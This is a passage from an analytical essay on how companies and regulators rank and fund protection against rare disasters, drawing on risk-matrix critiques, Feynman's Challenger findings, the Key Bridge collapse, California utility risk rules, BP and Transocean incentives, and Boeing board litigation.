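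If a company drills 1,000 such wells and they are independent, the chance of at least one blowout is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. Yet each of the 1,000 project registers correctly gives a blowout a likelihood score of 1. The company will also have about 500 delays, but it can budget for their total cost of close to $5 billion. Blowouts will most likely cost it nothing, but there is a 9.5% chance that they will cost $60 billion or more, which could bankrupt it.

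The scoring method matters only once somebody has described the disaster properly. BP's engineers at Macondo thought a well control problem would cost $1 million to $3 million, which would have ranked low under any formula.

### Cox's results on risk matrices

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, worked out the mathematics of these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). The paper's best-known claim is that a matrix can be worse than useless, meaning that a manager would do better to rank the risks at random. Eight to Late (2009), a project management blog, explains that this can happen when probability falls as impact rises.

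Even a two-by-two matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose a company scores frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. Hazards in the lower half of both scales are "low", hazards in the upper half of both are "high", and the rest are "medium". Suppose also that the frequency and severity of every hazard on the company's list add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is "medium", and its risk, frequency times severity, is 0.09. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is "low", but its risk is 0.14. Every "medium" hazard on the list has a risk below 0.125, and every "low" one has a risk of at least 0.125. A manager who dealt with the "medium" hazards first would be leaving the larger risks until last.

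This result depends on a list of risks chosen to produce it. Eight to Late points out that many projects combine frequent small problems with rare large ones, as the invented well does, so a loose negative correlation between frequency and severity is common. But a negative correlation doesn't always lead to bad rankings. If frequency multiplied by severity were the same for every hazard, all the risks would be equal and no ranking could be wrong. How badly a real matrix performs depends on where a company's risks fall and where it has drawn the lines between bands.

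Cox also set a minimum standard for matrices, "weak consistency", which requires every risk in the top colour, usually red, to be larger than every risk in the bottom colour, usually green. A matrix breaks this standard if it has a red cell in a likelihood band that runs down to zero, which is the band that holds the rarest disasters. Suppose a company colours the cell for "below 1% and above $100 million" red. That cell includes a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $1 billion, an expected loss of $1. The green corner of the same matrix includes a 0.5% chance of losing $10,000, an expected loss of $50. The company can still colour the cell red so that directors look at it, but red then no longer means "large risk".

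Julian Talbot, a risk consultant, defends matrices while conceding many of their limits. Talbot (2018) finds them very effective for getting quick results in a workshop, but warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In another article, Talbot criticises Cox's paper for its poor table of consequences and lack of proper likelihood descriptions. Clearer descriptions would help people agree on which band a risk belongs in, but the results above arise even when every risk is in the correct band.

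Cox also claimed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. But a company needs only the worst few risks to come out near the top, not a correct ranking of every pair. Finding out whether they do requires studying how real users score risks rather than analyzing the geometry of the matrix. Cox acknowledged that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

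In a later test, Ball and Watt (2013) had people use matrices to rate hazards in leisure activities and travel. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, even after long reflection. Drilling engineers rating oil wells may agree more than these assessors did. Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells risk management software, cites the study and argues that people should stop debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and use the time to map out possible accidents and check that the critical controls work. The company has a product to sell, but its advice is close to what a safety case already requires.

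### Estimating small probabilities

Replacing scores with expected losses helps only if somebody can estimate the probabilities, and for rare disasters the estimates can differ enormously.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

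A risk matrix would have concealed this disagreement. An engineer who thought the chance was 1 in 110 and a manager who thought it was 1 in 100,000 would both have scored the likelihood as 1 on the invented well's scale. If losing a shuttle cost $10 billion, the engineer's estimate implied an expected loss of about $90 million per flight, and the manager's implied $100,000. Having to write down their probabilities would at least have led them to argue about the difference.

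Feynman thought the engineers were much closer to the truth, partly because of the record of other rockets. About 1 in 25 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Allowing for early design faults that engineers had since fixed, he put the rate at perhaps 1 in 50. Special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but he doubted that 1 in 1,000 was attainable. Each shuttle had two of these rockets, so the chance that one would fail on a given flight was about double.

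NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

He used a similar method for the shuttle's main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Only three of those failures came in the second half of that time, so the engines were improving. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission took about 500 seconds, so the chance of failure was at least 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting the faults that engineers already knew about. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers 1 in 300, and NASA's managers again 1 in 100,000.

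NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle, but that record could not have shown whether the engineers were right to put the risk of loss at 1 in 100 per flight. Even at that risk, there was a 79% chance of flying 24 missions without a loss.

Near misses were better evidence. On earlier flights, hot gas had burned into the rubber seals of the booster rockets, which was never supposed to happen. On one flight it burned a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials described this as "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a beam on a new bridge cracking a third of the way through under a normal load, which would show that the bridge had no safety factor even though it was still standing.

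Sometimes the difficulty is simply that nobody has made an estimate. On 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali lost power and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. A standard calculation for the risk of such a collapse had existed since 1991, but the bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never run it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, ran it after the collapse and published the result in *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025).

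The calculation comes from a national association of state highway officials. An engineer multiplies the number of ships that pass in a year by the chance that a ship goes off course, the chance that it then hits a pier, and the chance that the hit brings down the bridge. A final factor allows for obstacles that would stop the ship first. In an invented example, 4,000 ships pass in a year, 1 in 10,000 goes off course, 1 in 10 of those hits a pier, and 1 in 20 of those hits brings down the bridge, which gives 0.002 collapses a year. Artificial islands that stopped nine in ten of the off-course ships would cut that to 0.0002.

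NTSB calculated that the Key Bridge had a 0.0029 chance of being destroyed each year, or about 1 in 340. That is almost 30 times the association's limit of 0.0001 for a bridge of such importance, and amounts to about an 8% chance of destruction within 30 years. NTSB made this calculation after the collapse, so hindsight might have affected its choice of inputs, but the association had set the formula and the limit long before.

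A score of 1 × 5 would have hidden the excess, but scoring was not the main failure. Federal officials had no power to require the calculation for bridges built before 1991, although the highway association recommended it. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* (2025) reports that the owner had sat on the national panel that produced the 1991 standard, so the owner must have known about the method.

The owner had other evidence, most of it reassuring. Inspectors found the bridge in satisfactory condition in 2021 and 2023 and rated its pier protection as working properly. These ratings covered the fenders' condition but not their ability to stop a modern ship. In 1980 a ship about a tenth of the Dali's weight had hit the same pier, and the fender stopped it. Workers rebuilt the fender to its original design, but ships calling at Baltimore then grew far larger.

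The NTSB found 68 other bridges that nobody had assessed using recent ship traffic. They have 30 different owners, who probably don't know whether their bridges are within the limit. If all 68 were as exposed as the Key Bridge, which is unlikely, the country should expect to lose one about every five years. No single owner would see that combined risk, just as no single drilling team sees the 9.5%.

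### Changes to the scoring and the objections to them

The smallest change is to make each band ten times as wide as the one below it. Suppose a likelihood of 5 means a chance above 10%, a 4 means 1% to 10%, and so on down to 1. Suppose also that an impact of 3 means $10 million to $100 million, and each further point means ten times more. The delay then scores 5 for likelihood and 3 for impact. The blowout scores 2 and 6, because the impact scale now continues up to $100 billion. The manager must now add the scores instead of multiplying them, because each point represents a factor of ten and powers of ten are multiplied by adding their exponents. Both risks total 8, which is about right. If the manager multiplies out of habit, the delay ranks higher, at 15 to the blowout's 12.

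Two risks in the same cell can still differ a hundredfold, and the scale must extend far enough in both directions. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator, described a seven-by-seven matrix of roughly this kind shared by the state's gas and electric utilities (CPUC, 2016). Its lowest likelihood band was "once every 100+ years", so an explosion expected once in 150 years got the same score as one expected once in 15,000. The commission's staff also objected that people naturally read numbers on an ordinary scale, so someone who sees a 6 and a 7 will think the events are similar, even if one is ten times as bad.

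Ranking by consequence alone would put the blowout first, whatever its probability. David Wood, an oil industry consultant, wrote after Macondo that extreme risks often "fall off the radar screen" of operational managers, who concentrate on events they see more often. As evidence, he noted that in 2010 the industry had no device ready to cap a deepwater well and had to build one while the oil flowed. Within about a year, more than ten companies had joined a group set up to provide such equipment. These companies had operated about 70% of the deepwater wells drilled in the Gulf from 2007 to 2009.

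The risk consultancy ABS Group describes current practice in almost the opposite way, claiming in JPT's *Three Mistakes Organizations Make When Evaluating Enterprise Risk* that most organisations look only at consequences and so can't set priorities. Neither Wood nor ABS Group offers survey evidence, and both sell advice on risk, but the objection to looking only at consequences is sound. A company with ten hazards that could each kill fifty people can't divide its budget by consequence alone if one has a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. Consequence is better for deciding which hazards directors must hear about than for deciding how much to spend on each.

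A company can also keep both terms but give extreme losses extra weight, such as by raising the cost to a power before multiplying it by the probability. The blowout's risk is 1.2 times the delay's with no extra weight, almost seven times with a power of 1.2, and about 93 times with a power of 1.5. Nothing in engineering determines which power is correct. Of California's large utilities, only Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) used a formula that emphasised severe events in this way. The commission's staff saw no reason why disasters should matter more to PG&E than to the other utilities, and recommended against such powers because they make the process harder to follow. They preferred to set a tolerance that falls as the possible damage rises.

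Another approach is to report the average of the worst outcomes separately. For the company with 1,000 wells, the average cost of delays in the worst 5% of cases is about $5.3 billion, barely more than the expected $5 billion. For blowouts it is about $66 billion, eleven times the expected $6 billion. The commission's staff proposed a measure of this kind, called a tail average, in CPUC (2024), arguing that it covers the whole extreme end of the distribution and gives stable results.

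The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group, called tail risk "of limited use" in its filing. According to CPUC's *Phase 4 Decision* (2025), TURN objected that a tail average ignores most possible outcomes, while an expected loss includes them all. That is true, and it is the reason for having both figures. A company that saw only the expected losses of $5 billion and $6 billion would not know that one of the risks could ruin it. TURN's objection is stronger if the tail average replaces the expected loss, because customers could then pay a great deal to avoid something extremely unlikely.

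The staff also suggested a curve showing the largest loss a utility may accept at each probability. In the simplest version, every point has the same expected loss, so a utility that may accept one death a year may also accept 100 deaths once a century. PG&E opposed this, arguing that it would permit events with very large losses.

No project register shows the 9.5%. With pooling, someone at head office calculates the chance of a blowout across all the wells and enters it in the enterprise register. Pooled records also make probabilities easier to estimate, as the records of 2,900 rockets did for Feynman. People usually object, as NASA did, that the other cases are too different to count. They are sometimes right, but they should have to explain which differences lower the risk and by how much.

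Pooling also requires an assumption about whether failures are independent. ABS Group gives the example of a winter storm that cuts off a plant's electricity and also stops the wells and gas plants that supply fuel for its backup generators. In the example of the 1,000 wells, the average chance of a blowout could still be 1 in 10,000 if there were a 1% chance that all the rigs shared a hidden defect that made a blowout 50 times as likely. A company that assumed independence would then overestimate the chance of at least one blowout (9.5% instead of about 7.4%) and underestimate the chance of two or more (0.5% instead of about 1.1%).

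### California's utility filings

California has tried several of these methods on real companies. On 9 September 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. *California's Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (Battis, 2022) traces the state's rules to this accident. An expert panel found that the state's utilities commission had no data for comparing how companies managed risk and no staff able to check a utility's analysis.

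The California Public Utilities Commission decides how much each utility may collect from its customers. CPUC (2014) requires a utility to submit a risk filing before each request for money. Every four years, a utility now describes perhaps a dozen of its worst safety risks, what it plans to do about them and what that will cost. Outside groups can challenge the figures before the utility makes its formal request.

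The utility must begin with its enterprise risk register. It calculates a safety value in dollars for every risk in the register and ranks the risks by that value. It then does a fuller calculation, which includes power cuts and financial losses, for the top 40% of the risks with a value above zero. This keeps a disaster from being dropped on the grounds that it is unlikely to affect the budget, but it does not help with a disaster that nobody put in the register.

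The method has changed a great deal since 2016, when the large utilities used the same matrix but different formulas. PG&E scored a near-worst case, the 95th percentile of possible outcomes, while Southern California Edison scored the "worst reasonable direct impact". PG&E gave safety 30% of the total weight, the same as financial loss. Edison also added up several scenarios for each risk, and the commission's staff pointed out that a more imaginative expert would therefore produce a higher score. The utilities admitted that none of their methods could show how much risk they removed per dollar spent.

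CPUC (2018) replaced these formulas with a weighted score and added a rule that safety must carry at least 40% of the weight. CPUC's *Phase II Decision Adopting Modifications to the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2022) replaced the score with dollar values and removed the safety minimum. CPUC illustrates the change with a hypothetical accident.

| Consequence | Old weighted score | Value in dollars |
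|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | 20% of the range × 50% weight = 10 | $200 million |
| 500 million customer-minutes without power | 25% of the range × 25% weight = 6.25 | $1.25 billion |
| $1 billion financial loss | 50% of the range × 25% weight = 12.5 | $1 billion |
| Total | 28.75 | $2.45 billion |

The old score depended on an arbitrary range. The 20 deaths earned 10 points because the scale ended at 100 deaths, and would have earned 5 if it had ended at 200. The dollar method removes that problem and lets anyone compare a risk with the cost of reducing it. But the deaths make up 35% of the old total and 8% of the new one. In this example, a utility that wanted to reduce its total would do better to prevent power cuts than to save lives. Sorting the register by safety first only partly makes up for this, because it affects which risks the utility analyses and not how it values them afterwards.

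In 2024 the commission also changed how utilities should estimate extreme wildfires, endorsing a truncated power law, a curve on which very large fires become rarer only gradually, up to a fixed maximum. Suppose that a loss ten times as large is one tenth as likely. Fires costing $10 million to $100 million, $100 million to $1 billion, and $1 billion to $10 billion would then each add the same amount to the expected loss. A utility that left out the last group because it had never had such a fire would miss a third of the expected loss from these three groups. The commission allows other models if a utility can justify them.

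Since August 2025 the utilities have had to show the consequences of every risk as a range of outcomes with probabilities, so a reader can calculate either the expected loss or a tail value. This makes a rare disaster easier to see in a filing than it was in 2016. But the commission doesn't require utilities to give it extra weight, and did not adopt the staff's proposal to make the tail average a standard measure.

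PG&E was the first to file under the dollar method, in 2024. SoCalGas and SDG&E, two utilities with the same owner, followed with their *Risk Quantification Framework* (2025), which replaced the weighted scores in their 2021 reports with dollar figures. The change makes it hard to tell whether the two companies have become safer, because the 2021 scores have no unit and can't be compared directly with the 2025 figures.

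It is also hard to tell whether spending moved towards rare disasters. When the commission adopted the 2018 rules, one commissioner predicted in Utility Dive that they would transform how utilities decide what to spend on safety. Until 2025, though, utilities did not have to report how much total risk remained on their systems or how it had changed since their first filing. TURN complained that the utilities did not show this progress when they asked for money. The commission now requires this reporting, despite objections from PG&E, which thought the historical graphs unnecessary, and from SoCalGas and SDG&E, which thought the results could be conjectural and misleading. The commission also requires each utility to show the best set of projects it could buy with 85%, 90%, 95% and 100% of its forecast costs. In a few years, these reports may show whether spending has moved towards rare disasters.

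The clearest link so far between the calculation and spending concerns power lines. Burying them prevents wildfires but is expensive. In December 2025 the commission limited its special programme for burying lines to projects whose benefits at least equal their costs, according to Energy Central (2025). This rule does not show that utilities have changed what they build, and it is an ordinary cost-benefit test, which is weaker than ALARP.

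Such a rule makes the decision depend heavily on the probability estimate. For the invented well, suppose a precaution costs $2 million and halves the chance of a blowout. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the precaution saves $3 million in expected losses and passes the test. If a manager puts the chance at 1 in a million, the expected saving is only $30,000 and the precaution fails. Both probabilities would score a 1 on the old matrix. California's method shows the difference and lets outsiders challenge the estimate, but the estimate may still come from people who want to avoid the expense.

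The commission has not decided how much risk is too much. Borden (2023) pointed out in a presentation to consumer advocates that the rules did not address this. The commission's staff suggested eventually moving to a standard such as ALARP, but in 2025 the commission put off the question. Energy Central's *New Rulemakings at the CPUC* reports that the commission opened a proceeding on 30 April 2026 that is meant to add a formal risk tolerance. For now, Californians accept whatever risk remains after the projects that the utilities propose and the commission agrees to fund.

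## Do pay, boards and liability decide which risks get attention?

California's rules give utilities better figures for ranking their risks. But the people who produce and read those figures also respond to their bonuses, the questions directors ask and what a disaster would cost them. If all of these favour saving time and money, even an excellent register could go unused.

### What BP and Transocean rewarded

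In 2008 BP began an "every dollar counts" programme to make drilling more efficient. After the Macondo blowout, investigators from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement read the 2009 appraisals of 13 BP employees who worked on the well. Twelve of the appraisals included cost savings as a specific measure. BP also judged its drilling staff on whether they delivered wells under the authorised budget.

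Managers higher up were under the same pressure. A former vice-president for drilling testified to "incredible pressure" to cut costs in 2008 and 2009, when BP was also raising his production targets. The man in that job at the time of the blowout told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that his performance contract had several goals for containing costs and none for process safety. The cost targets cut the unit's 2009 operating budget by about 10%.

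The figure of 12 out of 13 is weak evidence against BP, because most companies judge staff partly on cost, and a rival that never had a blowout might have scored 13 out of 13. The measures missing from BP's appraisals matter more. The Bureau's panel found no measure of workplace safety comparable to the one for cost, while the Chemical Safety Board found personal safety goals in BP's performance contracts, such as a lower injury rate. The two accounts differ on personal safety, but neither describes a target for keeping oil and gas in the well. In interviews, BP's drilling managers and engineers said that the company's safety audits and scorecards dealt mainly with personal safety, and that their team meetings dealt with nothing else.

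The former vice-president also said he had tried to stop managers from pressuring rig supervisors about cost and time. He may well have tried, but doing so conflicted with the targets in his own contract.

Transocean, which owned the rig, set its bonuses by formula. The executives' weights in the table come from the Chemical Safety Board, and the other weights come from the Bureau's panel.

| Staff | Cost or financial results | Safety | Other |
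|---|---|---|---|
| Senior executives | 70% | 20% | 10% for building new rigs |
| Division and rig employees | 60% | 20% | 20% for individual performance |
| Rig managers | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% at the company's discretion |

Rig managers had the smallest fixed share for safety, although Transocean could have used the discretionary half to reward it. The panel found no evidence that the company directly rewarded anyone for putting off maintenance, but it thought the formula, which counted downtime and lost revenue, gave staff conflicting priorities.

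A bonus can give a manager a much stronger financial reason to postpone a safety repair than to order it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rig manager's target bonus is $40,000, of which $15,000 depends on costs. A repair would stop the rig for three days and reduce the cost part by a tenth, or $1,500. It would also cut the yearly chance of a blowout from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Even if a blowout cost the manager the whole bonus, the repair would protect an expected $40,000 × 0.0005, or $20. The repair would therefore reduce the bonus by 75 times as much as it protects. Most managers care about more than their bonus, so this one may order the repair anyway.

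Even the safety part of the executives' bonus had little to do with blowouts. In 2009 Transocean based it on the injury rate, the potential severity of incidents, and the number of dropped objects that could have seriously hurt someone. In 2010, the year of the blowout, the formula produced a safety payout of 115% of target. A board committee used its discretion to set the injury-rate component to zero because of the eleven deaths, which reduced the payout to 67.4%. If safety still made up a fifth of the total, this cut each executive's bonus by about 9.5% of the total target. Transocean described 2010 as its "best year in safety". After a public outcry, its chief executive apologised and the executives' safety bonuses went to the families of the dead.

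### Why low injury rates say little about explosions

Transocean's formula could produce 115% because an injury rate counts cases regardless of severity. The usual rate is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 people work in a year. A death and a cut that needs stitches each count as one case. Suppose a company's staff work 30 million hours a year and suffer 112 recordable injuries, a rate of 0.75. An explosion that kills eleven workers would raise the rate to 0.82, and preventing eleven recordable wrist sprains would bring it back to 0.75.

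Most recordable injuries come from falls, cuts and dropped tools, so the injury rate may not change if neglect raises a plant's yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Even at the higher risk, the plant will probably go ten years without an explosion.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists several companies that had serious accidents despite excellent injury records. A Phillips chemical plant had gone several million working hours without an injury that kept anyone off work before explosions killed 23 people there in 1989. Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award a few weeks before a heat exchanger burst in April 2010 and killed seven people. CITGO's refinery in Corpus Christi, Texas, won the same award that year for its low injury rate in 2009, a year in which it had a major fire and released highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. At the time of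 the Deepwater Horizon blowout, visiting executives were on the rig helping to celebrate its low injury rate.

These examples all come from companies that had accidents, so they don't show that plants with few injuries are more dangerous than others. But they show that a low injury rate is a poor reason for leaving a plant alone, as BP's executives did at Texas City. The CITGO award is the clearest example because the judges honoured a year that included the kind of accident the award should have discouraged.

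BP was still relying on injury rates after Macondo. In July 2010 Tony Hayward, then its chief executive, told employees that injuries and deaths had been falling and that the blowout was "a terrible exception to that trend", although the trend had never measured the risk of a blowout.

### Measuring and rewarding process safety

A process safety indicator tracks the condition of the barriers against a catastrophic accident, or the work of maintaining them. Examples include the number of overdue tests on critical valves, the number of kicks in a well, and the time a crew takes to respond to each kick. Unlike blowouts, kicks and overdue tests happen often enough for managers to see a trend.

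BP's 2009 report on safety in the Gulf of Mexico had rows for overdue inspections and tests, completed studies of major accident risks, and the resulting actions, but no numbers in any of them. It gave contractors' injury rates to two decimal places. The report included leaks and spills but had no row for kicks (unplanned flows of fluid into a well), although several of the rigs BP hired from Transocean had experienced them. BP's senior executives and board received a similar quarterly report, which had no targets to compare the figures with.

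Steven Newman, Transocean's president, had noticed the same weakness in his own company. In a September 2009 email, seven months before the blowout, he complained that the company's indicators "have nothing to do with actually preventing accidents". He suggested asking the person in charge of each rig how many tasks had gone ahead without a discussion of the hazards. He expected them all to answer zero, which would let him ask how they knew.

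Tying bonuses to better indicators might help, because staff tend to work on whatever their managers reward, but they may also learn to produce good numbers. Transocean required everyone on a rig to hand in one card a day describing safe or unsafe behaviour. Some of the Deepwater Horizon's crew hesitated to report colleagues for fear of getting them punished, while others filled in pointless cards to meet the quota. The rig's safety meetings discussed how many cards people had written, not what the cards said. A bonus for having fewer kicks could do more harm, since it would give a crew a reason to call a small kick something else. A bonus for responding quickly to unannounced drills would be harder to cheat on and would reward a skill the crew needs in a real emergency.

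At a 2012 Chemical Safety Board hearing on indicators, speakers wanted measures that cover specific barriers and that staff could act on. One warned that collecting data which directors do not understand or use "leads to cynicism". This is sensible advice based on experience, but it doesn't test whether the bonuses work. Blowouts are too rare to show whether the bonuses helped, as they are for safety cases, so a test would have to count barrier failures.

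Requiring a safety case does not fix pay incentives either. Britain had required offshore safety cases for years when regulators ran a multinational audit in the North Sea in 2012 and 2013. They found that companies' performance measures often focused on drilling progress, with little or no mention of well control, and that penalties for downtime were common. The auditors worried about how those penalties might affect the person at the drilling controls.

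### The Boeing directors

Directors approve executives' pay and decide what to question them about. Outsiders rarely learn what a board discussed, but Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 44,100 internal documents before suing its directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

The shareholders sued in Delaware on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to Boeing. Under Delaware law, directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith. Shareholders can show this by proving that the directors either made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting the company's most important risks to the board, or had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings. Lawyers call these suits "Caremark claims", after a 1996 case, and shareholders seldom win them.

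In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the case against the directors to go ahead on both grounds. *Boeing*, by the lawyers Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, summarises her ruling. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general, but when it considered safety at all it "primarily focused on financial risks to the Company". Its annual updates to the full board on compliance risks did not address aircraft safety. Employees could report concerns to managers through an internal system, but that system "had no link to the Board", and the engineers' concerns never reached the directors.

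Little changed at Boeing after the first crash. Managers took a week to tell the board about it, then called an optional meeting. The chief executive blamed the crew and concentrated on public relations. That year's update on compliance risks still did not list product safety. The engineers at Macondo had recorded a danger to life as a cost, and on this account Boeing's directors were treating one in much the same way.

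However, Zurn was ruling on the directors' request to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, a judge assumes that the shareholders' factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim, so her ruling did not establish what had happened. She also inferred that directors had not discussed safety at meetings whose minutes did not mention it. That inference is reasonable because the company had handed over more than 630,000 pages, but some directors may have had conversations that nobody wrote down.

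No court tested the allegations, because the directors agreed in November 2021 to settle for $237.5 million. They did not admit wrongdoing, according to Carrier Management (2021), and up to $29.7 million was to go to the shareholders' lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) puts the cost of the crashes to Boeing at more than $20 billion, so the company recovered about 1% of its losses. The directors paid nothing. Under the agreement, quoted in ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 Max Settlement*, the sum "shall be paid by the Insurers on behalf of Defendants to Boeing".

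The changes to the board probably mattered more than the money. Boeing agreed to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair. It also had to provide an ombudsperson, for at least five years, to hear concerns from employees who certify aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A new Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors would oversee the safety of Boeing's products.

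### What changed by the second Boeing case

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug's four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back. They did not record the removal, and nobody inspected the plug afterwards. Shareholders sued the directors again, and the court dismissed the case in August 2026 (Zurn, 2026, *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

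By then Boeing's board was receiving a lot of safety information. Its Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The committee received "SMS Risk Register Reports" (SMS means safety management system) on problems such as debris left in aircraft and poor record-keeping. Directors also heard about the loss of experienced workers and about defects in parts from Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that made about 70% of each 737 MAX. Managers told the directors how they were addressing each problem. Zurn concluded that the board had been attentive to safety and that directors are not liable "merely because a general risk materialized".

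The settlement therefore seems to have changed what directors saw, which is evidence that a lawsuit can get a hazard onto a board's agenda. It is much less clear whether the change made the aircraft safer. One accident with minor injuries doesn't show that the new committee failed, and nobody knows what would have happened without the committee. Zurn also found that much of the reporting was unrelated to the causes of the door plug accident. A director could have read every report on debris, repairs and staffing and still not known that workers could open a door plug without recording it.

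The two rulings give directors a strong reason to ask for reports and a weaker one to check the results. Suppose a board learns that 500 safety repairs are overdue, questions the managers and hears that they have a plan. If the directors honestly believe the plan is reasonable, they have probably met their legal duty, even if most of the repairs are still overdue a year later. Directors who never asked about repairs would be at greater risk of liability. Delaware's judges accept this because they do not want to use hindsight to punish honest mistakes. Zurn stresses the "vast difference" between a flawed effort to oversee a company and a conscious disregard for the duty to oversee it.

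Delaware courts also separate legal compliance from business risk. Zurn quotes an earlier ruling in which the court noted that no Delaware case had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk. Aircraft safety is heavily regulated, so directors who ignore it may also be ignoring the law. Shareholders would find it harder to sue over an equally dangerous hazard that no regulation covers.

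The shareholders in the second lawsuit also wanted directors and officers to return incentive payments, alleging that the payments depended on unsafe production targets. Zurn dismissed that claim along with the rest, so the court never examined whether the targets were unsafe.

### Britain's declaration on controls

Britain's Financial Reporting Council now asks boards to declare in the annual report whether the company's "material controls" were effective on the last day of its financial year. Boards also describe any that were not and what they have done or will do about them. The council added this provision to the corporate governance code in 2024, and it applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026. The provision covers operational controls as well as financial ones, so an oil company could include its precautions against a blowout.

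This declaration goes further than Delaware law in one respect, because a director who has to vouch for a control has a reason to find out whether it works. But each board decides which controls are material, and a company may depart from the code if it explains why. National Grid's broken fire suppression system at North Hyde would probably not have seemed material to so large a company, although the fire there closed Heathrow. The declaration also covers only a single day, so a barrier that failed in March and worked again by December would not have to appear in it. Companies whose financial year is the calendar year will publish their first declarations in 2027, which will show whether any of them reports a failed barrier against a catastrophic accident.

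### Disasters that cost more than the company is worth

A board that acts entirely in its shareholders' interests may still spend too little on preventing a disaster, because most of the damage can fall on other people. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has an accident that causes $500 billion of damage. The victims could take everything the company owned and still be $450 billion short. The shareholders would lose their shares, but the law does not normally make them pay the rest.

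The company therefore has a financial reason to count a $500 billion disaster as a $50 billion one. A safety system that halved the chance of the accident would be worth $250 million a year to society as a whole (0.0005 × $500 billion), but only $25 million a year to the company. If the system costs $100 million a year, shareholders are better off without it.

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay damages "judgment-proof". Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such people and companies have too little reason to take care or to buy insurance against the harm they might do.

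Companies have the least incentive to take precautions that limit the damage. Equipment that reduced the cost of the accident from $500 billion to $100 billion would save the victims hundreds of billions of dollars, but the company would go bankrupt either way and so would gain nothing by installing it.

The same cap can distort an otherwise sound risk register. The accident's expected loss is $500 million a year, but a company that counts only its own losses would record $50 million. A run of late deliveries costing $80 million a year would then rank above the accident. California's dollar values avoid this error because they include deaths and power cuts suffered by customers.

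Governments can respond by making the company insure itself against the full $500 billion. If the premium equals the expected loss, it starts at $500 million a year. An insurer that could check the new safety system would reduce the premium to $250 million, so the company would spend $100 million a year on the system to save $250 million. But if the insurer can't tell whether the system works, the premium stays the same, and the company has even less reason to install it because someone else will now pay for the disaster. Insurers also probably couldn't pay out $500 billion, so in practice the government would bear much of the loss.

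A regulator can instead require the precaution directly. Under the ALARP test, the company compares the cost of the safety system with the harm to everyone at risk, regardless of what the company is worth. A system that costs $100 million a year and prevents $250 million of expected harm easily passes. Regulators can also act before anyone dies. Within three weeks of the door plug accident, the FAA froze Boeing's plans to expand 737 MAX production, in effect capping it at 38 aircraft a month. This affected Boeing long before any court ruled on the shareholders' claims.

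Regulation works badly if the regulator knows much less than the company, which was Leveson's worry about safety cases. In a 1984 paper comparing regulation with liability, Shavell treated this gap in knowledge as a reason to rely on liability, and a company's inability to pay damages as a reason to rely on regulation. Catastrophic hazards often involve both problems, so a government has good reason to combine regulation with liability.

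### Whether the fear of ruin is enough

One objection is that disasters are already terrible for the companies and managers responsible. BP expected to pay more than $40 billion after Macondo. Boeing's crashes cost it over $20 billion, and commercial aircraft fell from about 62% of its revenue in 2017 to 45% in 2019, according to Weinstein and colleagues. Brazilian prosecutors charged Vale's former chief executive with homicide. A selfish company should want to prevent such accidents, and their rarity suggests that most companies try.

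The objection is a good argument against blaming Macondo on limited liability. BP survived and paid for the damage, so it had a strong financial reason to prevent a blowout, but the employees making the decisions did not act on it. Shavell's argument applies to larger disasters or smaller companies.

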